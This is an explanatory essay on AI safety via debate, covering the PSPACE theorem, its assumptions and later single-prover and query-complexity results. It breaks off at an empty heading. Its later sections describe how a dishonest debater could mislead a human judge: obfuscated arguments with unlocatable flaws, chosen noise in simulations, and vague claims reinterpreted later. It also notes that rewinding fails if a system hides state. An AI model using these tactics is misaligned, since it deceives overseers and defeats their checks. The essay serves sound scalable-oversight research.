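# The PSPACE argument for AI safety via debate and its limits

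## What the 2018 theorem says and how it is proved

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems whose work people can no longer check unaided. Two AI systems argue in front of a human, who picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and supported it with a theorem from computational complexity, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Roughly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in a class called PSPACE by listening to two perfect debaters. If the same judge only inspects a single proposed answer, the judge can settle only questions in a class called NP, which most theorists believe is much smaller.

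The proposal is motivated by tasks whose answers people cannot judge unaided. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, and an AI system can learn these by imitation. They cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but they can recognise when these are done well, so a system can learn from their ratings. For harder tasks, a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even after seeing it. A second system could point out flaws in the answer, but an alleged flaw may itself be mistaken, and so may an objection to that allegation. Irving and colleagues extend this exchange of objections into a full debate.

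### The debate game

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. The judge follows an instruction, for instance to choose the debater who "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and each debater learns to maximise its chance of winning. After training, the system can give its opening answer without running a debate.

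Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice now switches to Hawaii, she loses, because the switch concedes that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The full case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints far too big to show anyone. A debate follows one path through it, which here covers the passport but not the beaches or the weather. If both debaters are strong, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice watching two experts play the board game Go can understand the final score without understanding the moves.

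Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. This is Irving and colleagues' central claim, and they call it an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Their theorem describes an idealised setting in which it always holds.

### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity classes are collections of yes-or-no problems. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Theorists use polynomial time as the formal stand-in for "feasible" because polynomials grow much more slowly than exponentials. At $n = 100$, for example, $n^3$ is a million and $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$.

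P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but checking a proposed group takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair.

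PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The lack of a time limit makes the class large, because $n$ bits of memory have $2^n$ possible states and a computation may pass through most of them. Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, because a machine can try every candidate proof in turn, reusing the same memory. PSPACE also contains perfect play in turn-limited Go on boards of any size, and running a deterministic simulation for exponentially many steps, provided that its state fits in polynomial memory.

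### Climbing from one answer to a long debate

To get a theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$. It reads the question $q$, plus anything the debaters have written, and outputs yes or no. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. Both have unlimited computing power. (Complexity theorists call the debaters "provers" and the judge a "verifier".)

With no debaters, $H$ answers the question alone and can solve exactly the problems in P. If Alice can write one message $x$, the solvable problems are those where the right answer is yes exactly when some $x$ makes $H$ answer yes, written $\exists x.\,H(q,x)$. These are the problems in NP, with $x$ as the short proof.

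In the next case, Bob replies with a message $y$. Alice can be sure of winning only if there exists an $x$ such that, for all $y$, the judge says yes, which is written $\exists x\,\forall y.\,H(q,x,y)$. For example, if $x$ and $y$ are single bits and the judge says yes when they are equal, Bob can always win by answering with the opposite of Alice's bit. The statement "there exists an $x$ such that, for all $y$, $x = y$" is therefore false. The quantifiers are in the same order as the moves, and this order matters because Alice could win by copying Bob's bit if he went first.

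A more useful problem at this level is to decide whether a given logical formula has a shorter equivalent. Alice writes down a shorter formula. If she is wrong, Bob writes down an input on which the two formulas give different outputs, and the judge evaluates both on that input. Without Bob, the obvious way to check Alice's formula would be to try all $2^n$ inputs. Fortnow (2005) recounts in *Beyond NP* that Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer discovered these higher levels in 1972 while trying to classify a close relative of this problem.

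Each further move adds a quantifier and climbs one level. Irving and colleagues pair the levels with methods of machine learning.

| Moves | The answer is yes exactly when | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $H(q)$ | P | supervised learning from the judge's own answers |
| 1 | $\exists x.\,H(q,x)$ | NP | reinforcement learning on the judge's ratings |
| 2 | $\exists x\,\forall y.\,H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P | two-round games |
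| a fixed number $n$ | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,\ldots)$ | $\Sigma_n$P | $n$-round games |
| polynomially many | the same, with a number of moves that grows with $q$ | PSPACE | games of variable length |

The levels with a fixed number of moves together make up the polynomial hierarchy. The last row is the theorem.

### The theorem and its proof

By Theorem 1 of the paper, for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate of polynomially many steps, solves the problem. Optimal play means that each debater always makes the move that gives it the best result against the best possible replies.

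The proof in Irving and colleagues is two sentences long and relies on a theorem in Michael Sipser's standard textbook. For every PSPACE problem, the theorem gives a judge $H$ and a polynomial number of moves such that the answer to $q$ is yes exactly when $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,\ldots)$ is true. If we read the formula as a game, it is true exactly when Alice has a winning strategy. So when both play optimally, Alice wins if the answer is yes and Bob wins if it is no.

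The proof relies mainly on the textbook theorem, which goes back to Stockmeyer and Meyer, that deciding the truth of quantified Boolean formulas (formulas in true-or-false variables, each governed by "there exists" or "for all") is PSPACE-complete. This means that the problem is in PSPACE and every other PSPACE problem translates into it in polynomial time. The main idea is to cut a long computation in half repeatedly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches this idea as a debate.

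A machine that solves the problem and whose complete state fits in $s$ bits has at most $2^s$ different states. If it returned to an earlier state it would loop forever, so a run that finishes takes fewer than $2^s$ steps. Alice claims that the machine, started on $q$, is in an accepting state after $2^s$ steps (a machine that finishes early stays in its final state). She then writes down the machine's state at the halfway point. This splits her claim into two, one for each half of the run, and if the original claim is false, at least one of the two new claims is false. Bob picks a half to dispute, Alice writes down the state at its midpoint, and so on. After $s$ rounds only one step of the computation remains, and the judge checks whether the machine's rules allow it.

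An honest Alice gives the true midpoint state each time, so she can defend whichever half Bob chooses. If Alice's claim is false, Bob chooses a false half each round until a single step is left. The debate has about $s$ rounds with messages of about $s$ bits, so its length is polynomial even though the computation it settles may be exponentially long. Alice's midpoints correspond to "there exists" and Bob's choices to "for all".

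Conversely, a computer can work out the winner of any debate with polynomially many moves of polynomial length and a polynomial-time judge, using only polynomial memory. It explores the tree of possible debates one line at a time, storing only the current line and, for each position on it, whether a winning move has turned up. It then backs up and reuses the space. The search may take exponential time. Debate under these rules can therefore decide every problem in PSPACE but none outside it, and making the debaters stronger would not change that.

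None of this mathematics was new in 2018. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, in *Alternation*, published in 1981 from conference papers of 1976, proved both directions for "alternating" machines, in which some branching steps need only one successful branch and others need every branch to succeed. "Space is just alternating time", as Computational Complexity (2006) summed up the result. Fortnow had even described, in 2005, two players who take turns writing down bits until a polynomial-time "judge" names the winner, and had noted that finding out who wins is PSPACE-complete. What Irving and colleagues added was the interpretation, with a human overseer as the judge and AI systems in training as the players. (A judge who tosses coins while questioning a single prover also reaches PSPACE, by a harder proof.)

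A later refinement reduces how much of the debate the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice write out the judge's calculation as a circuit, with a value for each gate, and let Bob point to one faulty gate. The judge reads only Bob's pointer and three of Alice's values, which is about $\log_2 m + 3$ bits for a circuit of $m$ gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, which is a little low because $m$ may be some power of the input length $n$. If $m = n^2$, the bound is 43 bits, still far less than a transcript of millions of bits.

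### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues work through one example, the exact number of primes below $2^n$. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). At each turn, she must split the disputed range in two and give a count for each half, and Bob says which count is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's split | True counts | Half that Bob disputes |
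|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 = 4 + 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 = 1 + 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 = 1 + 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 = 0 + 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 alone |

Alice has now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and Bob wins.

If Alice had put the extra prime in the left half by claiming 7 = 5 + 2 at the first split, Bob would have gone left instead of right. She could not have used counts that don't add up, because the judge checks the addition. If she had said six and split truthfully, the debate would have ended at a single number about which she was right, whichever ranges Bob disputed.

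Sixteen integers took four splits, and in general $2^n$ integers take $n$ splits. A debate about the number of primes below $2^{100}$, a range of more than $10^{30}$ integers, would therefore take 100 splits and one primality test, which a computer can do in polynomial time. The fastest direct method of counting them known in 2018 needed about $2^{n/2}$ steps, or about $10^{15}$ in this case. Debate reduces only the judge's work. To choose the right half each time, Bob has to know or work out how many primes each half contains, and the theorem does not count that work.

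The same procedure can determine the result of a simulation after exponentially many steps, with Alice reporting the state at each midpoint. It works only if the simulation is deterministic. If each step includes random noise, a dishonest Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the end result is extremely improbable, and checking one step will not catch this. The theorem still holds if the random numbers are fixed in advance, though Irving and colleagues doubt that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game.

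### What the theorem assumes

The debaters have unlimited computing power. Without it, there is no guarantee that an honest debater can afford the moves that win.

The theorem also assumes that the debaters play optimally, and it does not cover how they learn to do so. It proves that the side with the right answer has a winning strategy, but not that training would find it, as Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They add that earlier analyses treat the judge as known. A debater that can predict exactly what will convince $H$ has an easier task than one that must discover it from verdicts.

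The theorem assumes that the judge makes no errors, though human judges do. In the prime debate, the result depends on one check at the end, so a judge who mistook 15 for a prime would declare Alice the winner and accept seven as the count.

The fourth assumption is that the judge $H$ can be chosen to suit the problem, as Theorem 1 allows. For primes, $H$ checks sums and one number's primality. For Go, it applies the rules and counts the score. Each choice brings its own conventions about what a legal statement is, such as "give the midpoint" or "pick a half". Formally specified problems don't each need their own judge, because all of PSPACE translates into quantified Boolean formulas and one judge for those formulas could handle every problem. But somebody has to write the formal specification. The holiday question doesn't come with one, and a human judge applies whatever standards they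 already have.

A polynomial number of moves can also be very large. A debate of $n^3$ moves about a question 1,000 symbols long would take a billion moves. The debates in the examples are short because halving is so efficient, but the theorem does not guarantee such short debates for every problem.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. In their conclusion, they say that better theory should remove two simplifications, the error-free judge and the unlimited debaters. They claim only that, in principle, the capacity of the models and people's ability to train them limit what debate can teach, and that the judge's weakness need not be the bottleneck.

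### Is PSPACE really larger than NP?

The comparison with judging a single answer is interesting only if PSPACE contains problems that NP does not. Nearly all complexity theorists believe it does, but as of December 2026 nobody has proved it, or even ruled out that P equals PSPACE. In one place, Irving and colleagues state that #P, the class of counting problems, is strictly smaller than PSPACE, which is also unproved.

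If NP equaled PSPACE, every "yes" answer that a debate can establish would have a short proof, so one debater could present it and Bob would not be needed. If P equaled NP, every level of the polynomial hierarchy would collapse into P, as Fortnow notes in his history, and the judge could work out alone anything that a debate with a fixed number of moves can establish. PSPACE might still be larger than P, so debates that lengthen with the question might still be worth having. A proof that P differs from NP would not show that NP differs from PSPACE.

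Recent mathematical results from AI systems have not settled either question. None of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 brings P versus NP closer to resolution, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity on 3 December that he still believes P and NP differ and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine".

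The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula built from three-variable clauses, takes time at least $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in late October, and so did Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm runs in time of about $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, which is below exponential but still far above polynomial. This does not close the gap between NP and PSPACE, because a faster search for short proofs does not create short proofs for problems that lack them. The speedup does not extend to all of NP either, since the algorithm offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem.

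## The case that the theorem is a useful guide

If PSPACE is larger than NP, the theorem gives a reason to prefer debate to having people rate answers. Training on human ratings can reliably reward only answers that a person can check, even if the model has unlimited ability. Debate raises this limit to a level that Irving and colleagues compare to training systems "exponentially smarter than the judge". The theorem therefore removes the worry that a low limit would count against debate however good the models became.

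Irving and colleagues cite the Go program AlphaZero as an example. It learned by playing against itself, with only the rules of Go as its judge. The rules determine who won a finished game but not whether a particular move was good, yet AlphaZero became far stronger than any human player. This supports the claim that a weak judge can train a strong player. It doesn't show that a fallible judge can do so, because the rules always score the game correctly.

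The proof also shows how debate should favour honesty, by letting the honest side narrow any disagreement to one checkable step. Irving and colleagues expect this to work for ordinary arguments too. If each choice halves the chain of reasoning in dispute, about ten choices would narrow a thousand steps to one.

### One prover already reaches PSPACE

If debate's appeal is that it can decide every problem in PSPACE, the second debater looks unnecessary. Adi Shamir proved in a 1992 paper that a judge who tosses coins while questioning a single prover can do the same. The result is written IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs. Questioning a single prover also looks safer than debate, because the judge catches a lying prover with high probability and doesn't need anyone else to argue for the truth.

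The proof turns a logical formula into a polynomial by writing 1 for true and 0 for false, and replacing "$x$ and $y$" with $xy$ and "$x$ or $y$" with $1-(1-x)(1-y)$. The polynomial agrees with the formula when the variables are 0 or 1, but it is also defined at other numbers. The judge works in a finite field, such as the integers modulo 101, and tests the prover's claims at random points.

A small counting problem shows how this exposes a false claim. Three of the four assignments make "$x$ or $y$" true, but the prover claims that all four do. The polynomial for "$x$ or $y$" is $g(x,y) = x + y - xy$.

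1. The judge asks for the sum of $g$ over $y = 0$ and $y = 1$, with $x$ left open. The true answer is $x+1$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To defend a total of 4, the prover has to send something else, such as $2x+1$.
2. The judge picks a random $x$, say 37. The prover is now committed to a sum of 75, when the true sum is 38.
3. The judge asks for $g(37,y)$. The prover sends $38-y$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 75 as required.
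4. The judge picks a random $y$, say 5, which commits the prover to 33. The judge then works out $g(37,5) = -143$, which is 59 modulo 101, and rejects.

Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the lie has at most a 1 in 101 chance of going undetected at each random choice. A larger field makes the chance negligible. The full proof handles "there exists" and "for all" in a similar way, with extra steps to keep the polynomials' degrees low.

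### Why a human judge breaks this proof

In the last step, the judge could evaluate the formula at (37, 5) because the judge could read the formula. Suppose we replace the formula with a person's verdict, such as whether a plan is safe given two facts. The person can answer for each of the four combinations of true and false, but not for truth values of 37 and 5. With two facts, the judge could ask all four questions and calculate the polynomial from the answers, but with $n$ facts this takes $2^n$ questions.

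Complexity theorists model such a person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but cannot be inspected. A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle. The debate theorem relativises because its judge asks the oracle only ordinary questions. The debaters halve the computation as before, and if the remaining step is a call to the oracle, the judge makes that call. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because with a random oracle, interactive proofs with a single prover almost certainly cannot decide every problem in PSPACE.

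Irving and Simon Marshall, of the UK AI Security Institute, turned this into a rule of thumb in 2025. To be relevant to AI safety, they wrote, "an interactive proof result must relativize" (quoted in Chen, Kalai and Xi, *How to Avoid Debate*, 2026). Relativizing is at best a necessary condition for relevance. A shared oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not those of the machines, and the rule does not apply when the judge is a program everyone can inspect.

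The rule also depends on treating people as black boxes, an assumption that favours debate over a single prover but also limits debate. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that IP = PSPACE does hold if the parties can query a low-degree polynomial that extends the oracle. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a class of problems that split into subproblems, no protocol with black-box access to human judgement can do substantially better than theirs. They conclude that the theory has to relax the black-box assumption to make more progress.

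### Cross-examination and larger classes

Irving's 2025 comparison covers two classes beyond PSPACE. NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have exponentially long proofs that a machine can check in exponential time. RE contains the problems whose "yes" answers a program can eventually confirm, however long that takes.

| Class | What the judge needs without an oracle | What the judge needs with any oracle |
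|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | one prover | two competing provers |
| NEXP | two provers who cannot communicate with each other | two competing provers, each able to query the other as an oracle |
| RE | two such provers who share entangled quantum bits | two competing provers with pointers into data of unlimited size |

The provers in the middle column may be trying to deceive the judge, together or alone. Those in the right-hand column must compete and play optimally, which is a much stronger assumption. Irving doesn't consider the last row practical, since no computer has unlimited memory.

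The NEXP entry on the right is debate with cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed in 2020. Suppose Alice claims that a map of $2^{100}$ regions can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours share a colour. She cannot write the colouring down. In an ordinary debate, Bob could ask her for the colour of one region and then of its neighbour, and she could make up a second colour to fit the first. Under cross-examination, he asks the two questions of separate copies of Alice, and neither copy sees the other's question. Each answer can then depend only on the region, so her answers amount to one fixed colouring. If no valid colouring exists, two neighbours must share a colour, and Bob shows the judge that pair.

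Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, ranked a wider set of training proposals by the complexity classes they access. He assumed a person limited to polynomial-time computation, models with unlimited computing power, and training that reaches its optimum. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in it, the person has some strategy under which any optimal model answers correctly. The corrected ranking is as follows.

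| Class | Proposals |
|---|---|
| P | imitating a person |
| PSPACE | debate |
| EXP (exponential time) | amplification, where a model imitates or seeks the approval of a person who can consult it; recursive reward modelling, where trained assistants help people to evaluate the next system; market making, where one model predicts a person's verdict and another tries to shift the prediction |
| NEXP | debate with cross-examination |
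| R (everything a computer can decide) | amplification and market making with pointers to text of any length |

The original ranking placed amplification and recursive reward modelling in PSPACE. A commenter sketched a proof that amplification reaches EXP, and Hubinger published a correction on 22 July 2020. In the proof, the person answers questions such as "what symbol is in cell $j$ of the machine's memory at step $i$?" by asking the model a few questions about step $i-1$. Even an exponentially large $i$ can be written in a short question. A debate that followed the same chain back to the start would need exponentially many rounds. Amplification avoids this because the proof assumes that training has already produced the right answer to every question in the chain. Amplification therefore ranks higher because it demands more of training rather than because it has a better overseer.

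Commenters disagreed about whether the ranking matters in practice. One, summarising the post for the Alignment Newsletter, trusted a learning algorithm more if it had been proven to succeed with unlimited data and computing power, and valued these results for the same reason. But they also pointed out that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows as problems get larger, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve any logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is NP-complete, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P.

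Another commenter thought a high rank was bad news, because if nobody can build machines that solve such hard problems, nobody can build the optimal models that the safety arguments describe. Someone replied, agreeing that arguments about optimal models may not apply to real ones and calling for guarantees that hold for suboptimal models.

Given these objections, a higher complexity class is poor evidence for a proposal on its own, and the mechanism behind the proof is better evidence. The Newsletter's commenter found the amplification proofs less convincing than the debate proof because they simulate a Turing machine step by step, which real systems are unlikely to do. The debate proof works by narrowing a disagreement, which the commenter called "similar to why we'd expect debate to incentivize honesty in practice".

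### Can one prover be enough after all?

In *How to Avoid Debate*, published in July 2026, Chen and colleagues challenge the need for a second debater. They accept Barbara, Chiesa and Guan's 2025 proof that no single-prover method can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore look for computations that are easier to check.

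A computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if, on every input, its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its oracle answers change. A prover who lies about the output must then falsify more than that fraction of the answers, so the judge can check a random sample of them. For example, a computation might use a million human verdicts as its oracle answers and tolerate 1% errors. If more than 1% of the recorded verdicts are false, a random sample of 200 has at most about a 13% chance of missing all the false ones, and a sample of 1,400 has less than a one-in-a-million chance. The judge must also check that the prover derived the output correctly from the recorded verdicts, which takes most of the technical work.

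Each of the paper's four main theorems provides a protocol in which an honest polynomial-time prover can convince the judge of a true answer. The theorems cover circuits that a small-memory program can generate, with input length $n$, depth $D$, $\ell$ oracle calls and questions of at most $m$ bits.

| Theorem | Computations covered | Secure against | Judge's oracle queries | Judge's running time | Rounds |
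|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | $\varepsilon$-robust; no oracle call depends on another's answer | any prover | $O(\sigma/\varepsilon)$ | $\tilde O(\sigma(m\varepsilon\ell D + m/\varepsilon + n))$ | $\tilde O(D)$ |
| 4.5 | $\varepsilon$-robust; calls in $d$ successive levels | any prover | $\tilde O(\sigma d/\varepsilon)$ | $\tilde O(\sigma d(m\varepsilon\ell D + m/\varepsilon + n))$ | $\tilde O(dD)$ |
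| 4.10 | $\varepsilon$-robust, polynomial size | polynomial-time provers | $O(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\mathrm{poly}(\lambda)(1/\varepsilon + n) + m/\varepsilon$ | $O(1)$ |
| 5.4 | polynomial size; the oracle is a polynomial of degree $\mathrm{poly}(n)$ | polynomial-time provers | 1 | $\mathrm{poly}(\lambda)(n+m)$ | $O(\log n)$ |

Here $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors. In Theorems 4.1 and 4.5, the judge accepts a false answer with probability at most $2^{-\sigma}$. Theorems 4.10 and 5.4 rely on cryptographic assumptions with a security parameter $\lambda$. Theorem 4.10 allows an error of up to 1/2 per run, and Theorem 5.4 a negligible one. Theorem 5.4 doesn't require robustness, but the judge must be able to query the oracle's polynomial at any point of the field. This could suit a database, whose entries can be extended to a polynomial, but a person cannot answer such queries.

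How many real tasks are robust is an open question. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, but this doesn't always help. Their own motivating example is a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. Suppose it has 1,000 passages and five people judge each one. Even if every panel is unanimous, changing three of the 5,000 verdicts can change the result from bad to good. The computation tolerates only two changes, so $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.0004. The protocol behind Theorem 4.10 samples $2/\varepsilon$ answers, which is at least 5,000, so it saves nothing, whereas in a debate Bob would point to the bad passage.

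The theorems also cover only computations that a polynomial-time prover can carry out, not all of PSPACE, and the judge needs a description of the computation. Chen and colleagues leave open the case of tasks that people don't know how to do.

Guan and colleagues reduce the judge's work for robust computations by letting the judge rewind the prover, which is the AI system. The judge saves a snapshot of the system and restores it before each question, so no answer can depend on the other questions, much as in cross-examination. After a one-time preparation, the judge's running time grows almost linearly with the input and output lengths and $1/\varepsilon$. The guarantee fails if the system can store information somewhere the judge doesn't rewind.

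In Guan and colleagues' largest test, the computation took a majority vote over about 67 million answers from an image classifier, and the judge typically needed only 80 of them. But they acknowledge that the judge could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many answers. The test therefore measures how much work the protocol takes but doesn't show a task that needs the protocol.

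### How much of the debate the judge must read

A high ceiling would be of little use if the judge had to read an enormous transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a function $f$, written $DQC(f)$, as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to decide correctly under optimal play. Their main theorem is

$$\mathrm{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : DQC(f) \le O(\log n)\}.$$

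The "/poly" means the judge may also use a polynomially long crib sheet, which can depend only on the length of the question.

The proof that every problem in PSPACE/poly needs so few bits starts from an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the judge's calculation gate by gate, and Bob points to a faulty gate. The calculation has polynomially many gates, so a gate's number takes only $O(\log n)$ bits. For the converse, a judge who reads $a\log_2 n$ bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, has fewer than $n^a$ places to look. A polynomial-size table can therefore list everything the judge might do, and this table is the crib sheet. The debaters can skip the rounds that the judge never looks at, which leaves a debate of polynomial length.

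The same check, applied directly to a function computed by a circuit of $s$ gates, gives $DQC(f) \le \log_2 s + 3$. For a billion gates, this bound is 33 bits, and a circuit a thousand times larger adds only ten. The bound cannot be improved much, because a function that depends on all $n$ of its input bits needs at least $\log_2 n$ bits. Letting the judge toss coins and err up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

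The result counts only what the judge reads. Alice still has to write a billion values so that the judge can look at three of them. The result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the judge works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens without either assumption.

They also leave open how human judgements affect the count. If one of the gates is a person's answer to a written question, someone has to read the question and answer it correctly. At eight bits per character, reading a 500-character question adds 4,000 bits to the 33 for the circuit.

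## The objection that honest debaters could not afford optimal play

The results that place debate at PSPACE or above all assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, and if the honest one doesn't have enough to find the winning moves, a liar may beat it.

### The argument from physical limits

The commenter who saw a high place in Hubinger's 2020 ranking as bad news had already raised this worry, arguing that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, but optimal debaters would solve such problems. The existing safety arguments are about optimal debaters, so by the commenter's reasoning they don't show that any system people could train is safe.

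The premise about machines is false if taken literally. As another commenter pointed out, an ordinary computer can run algorithms for problems outside P, though these algorithms take too long on large inputs. The objector replied that the premise was about what machines can do in practice. That is reasonable, but a debater might still play perfectly on questions small enough for it to solve.

Someone else argued that P in these theorems only stands for whatever a person can work out. The premise would then be that no machine can solve problems people can't, which is much less plausible. But the objector meant P itself, so the premise about optimal debaters holds as long as P differs from PSPACE.

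Nobody disputed that the safety arguments concern optimal debaters. Irving and colleagues had already written that no practical system can achieve optimal play. They hoped that debaters near the optimum would sometimes miss arguments but would not try to mislead the judge, a hope they called "far from a solid argument". The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats the theorem as a guarantee about real systems.

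Honest play in the prime-counting debate can require a huge amount of computation, because honest Alice has to know the exact count before she starts. For primes below $2^{100}$, counting takes roughly $2^{50}$ steps, or 13 days at a billion steps a second. For primes below $2^{200}$, the debate is only twice as long, but counting takes about $2^{100}$ steps, or 40 trillion years at the same speed.

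Changing the rules of debate can't remove this limit. Suppose that honest Alice always wins when the answer is yes, honest Bob always wins when it is no, and both run in polynomial time. Then either debater could find the answer alone in polynomial time, by simulating the two honest strategies against each other and checking who wins.

This objection need not matter for safety, because an overseer mainly wants to learn what a system already knows. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on their experiments, Barnes and Christiano describe the aim as a method that favours the right answer whenever a model can efficiently find it, using a feasible amount of human judgement and computing. The experiments suggest that debate can fail at this more modest aim too.

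### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of human judges. They recruited judges online and kept those who passed a critical-reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would be too hard for them. In each round, the debaters made claims and raised objections, and the debate then continued on one disputed claim.

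Barnes and Christiano changed the rules several times to stop dishonest tactics. For instance, they introduced cross-examination because a liar could make a vague statement and later give it whatever meaning was convenient. But they found no way to stop a liar from building an argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate. As far as they could tell, such an obfuscated argument was possible for every physics question they were studying.

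To see the method in logic, suppose Alice has to defend a false claim $F$. She picks a statement $A$ that is as likely to be true as false and that neither debater can check, and claims both "$A$" and "$A$ implies $F$". Exactly one of these is false, because a true statement doesn't imply a false one, and a false statement implies anything. She then defends each claim the same way, with new statements $B$ and $C$. This gives four claims, and which of them is false depends on facts that nobody in the debate knows.

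| If $A$ is | and | the only false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| false | $B$ is true | $B$ implies $A$ |
| false | $B$ is false | ($B$ implies $A$) implies $A$ |
| true | $C$ is true | $C$ implies ($A$ implies $F$) |
| true | $C$ is false | ($C$ implies ($A$ implies $F$)) implies ($A$ implies $F$) |

Ten rounds of this produce 1,024 claims, one of them false. Bob knows that $F$ is false, so he knows the argument contains an error, but every claim looks equally likely to be the false one. If he challenges one at random, he misses the false claim 99.9% of the time.

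Bob can honestly say that the argument has a flaw he can't find. However, a dishonest Bob can say the same about a long, correct argument. If the judge accepts the complaint, long correct arguments lose, and if the judge rejects it, obfuscated arguments win. Spot checks don't help much, because nearly every step of an obfuscated argument is correct.

Barnes and Christiano also give the example of a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime. Alice says it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. To pick out a false claim, Bob would have to factor the number, and no fast method for doing that is known. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than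 testing for primes. In a physics debate, though, he may have only an expert's feeling that Alice has set up the problem awkwardly, which is hard to justify to a layperson.

Judges also could not simply distrust long arguments, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest physics arguments less than halfway, and each already had about 30 claims. The judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a claim to favour the honest side. These are worked examples rather than measured failure rates, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But the examples show that the problem can arise in ordinary language as well as in cryptography.

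Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a randomised polynomial-time checker can verify. MA is a randomised version of NP, so in terms of complexity classes debate loses most of its advantage over judging a single answer. Debate might still let people verify arguments too long for them to read, if those arguments are small compared with the computation used in training.

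### Debaters who write everything out

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make Alice write out the whole argument in steps that Bob can check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that honest debaters can then win using a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They treat human judgement as an oracle and assume that the debaters can predict its answers.

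Suppose a computation takes $T$ steps, some of which ask a person a question. Alice writes down the result of every step, including her predictions of the human answers. Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, which requires asking a person at most one question. An honest Alice has to run the computation once, and an honest Bob has to run it once and compare his results with hers. Each needs about $T\log T$ time, where the logarithmic factor comes from keeping track of positions. For a million steps, this is about 20 million operations.

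The judge has to be able to look up parts of the transcript without reading it all. Even if the judge reads everything the debaters write, the halving procedure from 2018 takes the honest side only about $T\log T$ time, and the judge reads about $\log T$ snapshots of the machine's memory. The honest side could therefore already carry out the 2018 procedure whenever the computation was short enough to run.

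### Random steps

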